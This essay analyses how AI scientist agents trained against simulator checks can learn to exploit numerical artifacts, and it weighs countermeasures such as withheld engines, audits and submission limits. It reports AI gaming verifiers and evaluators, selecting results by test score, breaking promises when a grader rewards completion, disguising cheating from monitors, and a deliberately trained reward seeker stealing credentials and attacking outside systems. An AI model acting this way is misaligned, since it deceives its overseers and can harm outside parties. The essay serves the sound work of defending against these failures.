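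The agent can also get a false pass by choosing what to measure. In the spring program, a claim about the size of the energy surplus fails refinement. But the answer to "Does the energy rise?" stays yes as the timestep shrinks, until rounding interferes, so this yes-or-no observable looks perfectly converged. Fixing the observable before the run doesn't help if the agent has learned to propose stable questions from the start. The trainer also has to require a size in every claim.

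Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, saw related behaviour in AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The search sometimes moved toward stable but trivial solutions. It also exploited evaluators that tested a condition only at separate points. A function required to stay positive, for example, could dip below zero between those points without affecting the score. AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs and does not retrain the language model, so this is evidence of what a search finds, and only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from training.

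### Creatures that gained free energy

The oldest cases come from simulated evolution, in which a program copies, mutates and combines the designs with the highest scores. Sims (1994) used it in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* to breed simulated creatures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers, recounts that Sims's simulator first used Euler's method. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which accumulated integration errors and drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

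Fast motion benefits the agent because, as in the spring program, the error per update grows with the square of the frequency, so a vibration ten times faster gains energy a hundred times as quickly. In a bibliography of the field, Langdon quotes Sims's warning that bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

In a later project on soft robots, the simulator set a longer timestep for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved with only a few cells. At the resulting timestep, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the corrective force sent them vibrating across the floor. Selection had made the simulation less accurate, and an AI scientist that designs its own scenes could do the same in any engine that sets its timestep according to the scene.

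Agents trained by reinforcement learning also find such errors. In 2020, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described hide-and-seek agents in MuJoCo, some of which learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) cites that work as a reason to remove exploits from a simulator before training starts.

None of these creatures or agents had to pass a convergence test, and a smaller timestep would probably have shown that the twitching swimmers and vibrating robots relied on numerical errors. The cases are strong evidence that selection finds such errors, but only weak evidence about how often it finds ones that pass all four checks.

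### Selection by test score

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose among their own experiments. Both systems do machine-learning research and use an internal reward function to pick the most promising attempt. Luo and colleagues gave each function five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else.

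| System | Chose the best attempt, original scores | Chose the best attempt, test scores reversed | Chose the worst attempt, test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 49% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation scores, which stayed the same. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the worst attempt before the reversal. Luo and colleagues compare this to training on the test set, because the reported score no longer shows how well the method would do on new data.

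The experiment tested how finished systems select results, not how training changes them, and it did not involve physics. But it applies directly to the design mistake of letting a system see the second engine's result while deciding which anomaly to report, since that result is then no longer an independent test. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked flattering measures, though The AI Scientist v2 often replaced the specified measures with its own.

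### Models that respond to the grader

Training may also teach an agent to pay attention to the checks themselves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that an automatic grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

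The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of what the grader supposedly rewards grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The task involved promises in coding, so these numbers do not estimate how often an agent would exploit a simulator. But they suggest that long training can produce an agent that acts on what it expects the checks to accept, even when it has information about what its developers want.

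In a more extreme case, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments known to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which the starting model never did. In tests without a clear grader, it appeared well behaved. For an AI scientist, the settings of a hidden physics engine would be a similar answer key. A carefully built gate should be safer than those environments, but a trainer who rewards many false passes risks teaching the agent this kind of behavior, as well as accepting false findings.

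### What each countermeasure removes

Trainers can withhold an engine, so that its results never affect the reward. The software for evolving creatures that Chaumont, Egli and Adami built for *Evolution of Virtual Catapults* could switch physics engines on the fly. Testing in the withheld engine screens out artifacts that depend on quirks of the training engines, such as a faulty threshold in the collision code, but not artifacts from shared contact equations, object files or analysis scripts. If the agent's pass rate rises in the training engines but stays flat in the withheld one, the agent is probably learning the training engines' faults.

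Hidden tests gradually leak information when trainers reuse them. Each pass or fail conveys up to one bit. If a hidden tolerance lies somewhere between 0 and 10%, ten well-chosen claims can locate it to within 0.01%. This leak occurs even if the agent never sees the results, because a reward calculated from them changes its later behaviour. Luo and colleagues advise using a test set only once, for the final evaluation. A machine-learning team can collect new test data, but there are few independent physics engines to switch to.

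Randomising the timestep, solver and precision removes artifacts that need one exact combination of settings. An artifact that appears in half of all settings passes one random test 50% of the time, but passes five in a row only 3% of the time. One that appears in 95% of settings passes all five 77% of the time, so training will favour artifacts that hardly depend on the settings. Randomising also does not remove an artifact that arises because every solver converges to the same wrong limit.

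*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar problem that Charles Ofria had with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

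Conservation audits also examine the run that produced the claim. At every step, the program compares changes in energy, momentum and angular momentum with external work and forces. This would catch the can that shot out of its basket and the rod that gained energy from a collision rule, even if every engine reproduced them. The audit has to keep a running total. At a timestep of 0.01, every update of the spring program would pass a tolerance of 0.02% per step, even though the energy eventually more than doubles. The audit would still miss artifacts that obey all the audited laws, such as a block that hovers slightly above the floor, and false energy losses that look like friction.

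A trainer could instead require an explanation that predicts a new case. This removes flukes, such as a pile of blocks that landed strangely, but many artifacts follow regular laws and can pass the test. For example, an agent could claim that a spring's energy grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency. In a run of 10 time units with a timestep of 0.01, the energy rises by 10.5% at frequency 1. The claimed law then predicts a rise of 49% at frequency 2, which is what the program produces. The new case therefore has to change the computation as well as the spring, because this law would fail at a different timestep.

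The new case must also be one the explanation could get wrong. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that satisfy a verifier's unstated assumptions in reasoning tasks without doing the intended reasoning. For example, in a standard form of rule learning, a rule must cover every positive example and no negative one. A list of the positive examples would meet both conditions but would not predict any new cases.

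Limiting submissions reduces the number of lucky passes. With a 1% false pass rate, five artifacts have about a 5% chance of producing at least one false pass. But an agent that can run the same checks privately could test 500 artifacts and submit five that passed. The limit therefore has to count every candidate tested, which requires complete logs. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find flawed research projects in a sample where half were flawed. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. A limit does little against an artifact that passes the checks consistently, because the agent may need to submit it only once.

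The last option is to repair each artifact after finding it. Repair removes that artifact for every later user, but selection then favors another, as it did at first in the solar-panel project. The same thing happened when William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration. But repair sometimes works. Once the simulator's faults were fixed, Sims's creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

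Aggarwal and Welleck look for faults before training. One AI agent builds a simulation and four others audit it, including one that tries to break it using only permitted robot actions. The builder then fixes the faults they report. This process runs for three rounds, whether or not the auditors are still finding faults. All the agents use the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, so they may overlook the same faults.

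### In the reward, or only before publication

A trainer could avoid some of this pressure by rewarding the agent on some other signal and using the checks only to decide which of its findings to publish. Training would then not directly favour artifacts that pass the checks.

Developers of language models have faced the same choice with monitors that look for cheating. Deng and colleagues warn that interventions during training encourage models to disguise their cheating. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalised models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it added a monitor to its training environments and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

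Adding more checks to the reward may not solve the problem. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Højmark and colleagues suggest this happens because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many different environments. Neither result comes from an agent that does science in a simulator.

The main argument against a publication filter is that the agent still has to learn from something. If that signal is surprise alone, the agent will send the filter many artifacts. Developers can also reintroduce selection. A team that compares twenty training runs and keeps the one with the most published findings is also selecting for false passes, though more slowly. Penalties do sometimes work. Li and colleagues' audits brought cheating on programming problems close to zero, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes reward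 changes that suppressed unwanted formatting. Both teams could recognise the behaviour they wanted to remove, which is harder with an artifact that passes every check.

The choice depends on what the agent does after it stops producing ordinary artifacts. In the earlier example, about five of the 990 ordinary artifacts pass, as do five of the ten persistent ones. If the agent learns from the reward to avoid ordinary artifacts and puts the saved effort into real effects, false passes fall from ten to five. If it replaces all 990 ordinary artifacts with persistent ones, false passes rise to 500. Without further protection, the second outcome seems more likely, because persistent artifacts are probably much easier to find than real effects.

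This favours splitting the checks between training and final testing. Timestep refinement and conservation audits can go into the reward, because they teach the agent to avoid ordinary errors and the trainer can run them on many claims. The trainer should keep at least one independent engine out of the reward and use it only to test findings before publication. If a growing share of rewarded claims fails in that engine, the trainer should pause training until the cause is found. Each such decision leaks a little information about the withheld engine into training, but far less than using its results to reward every claim would.
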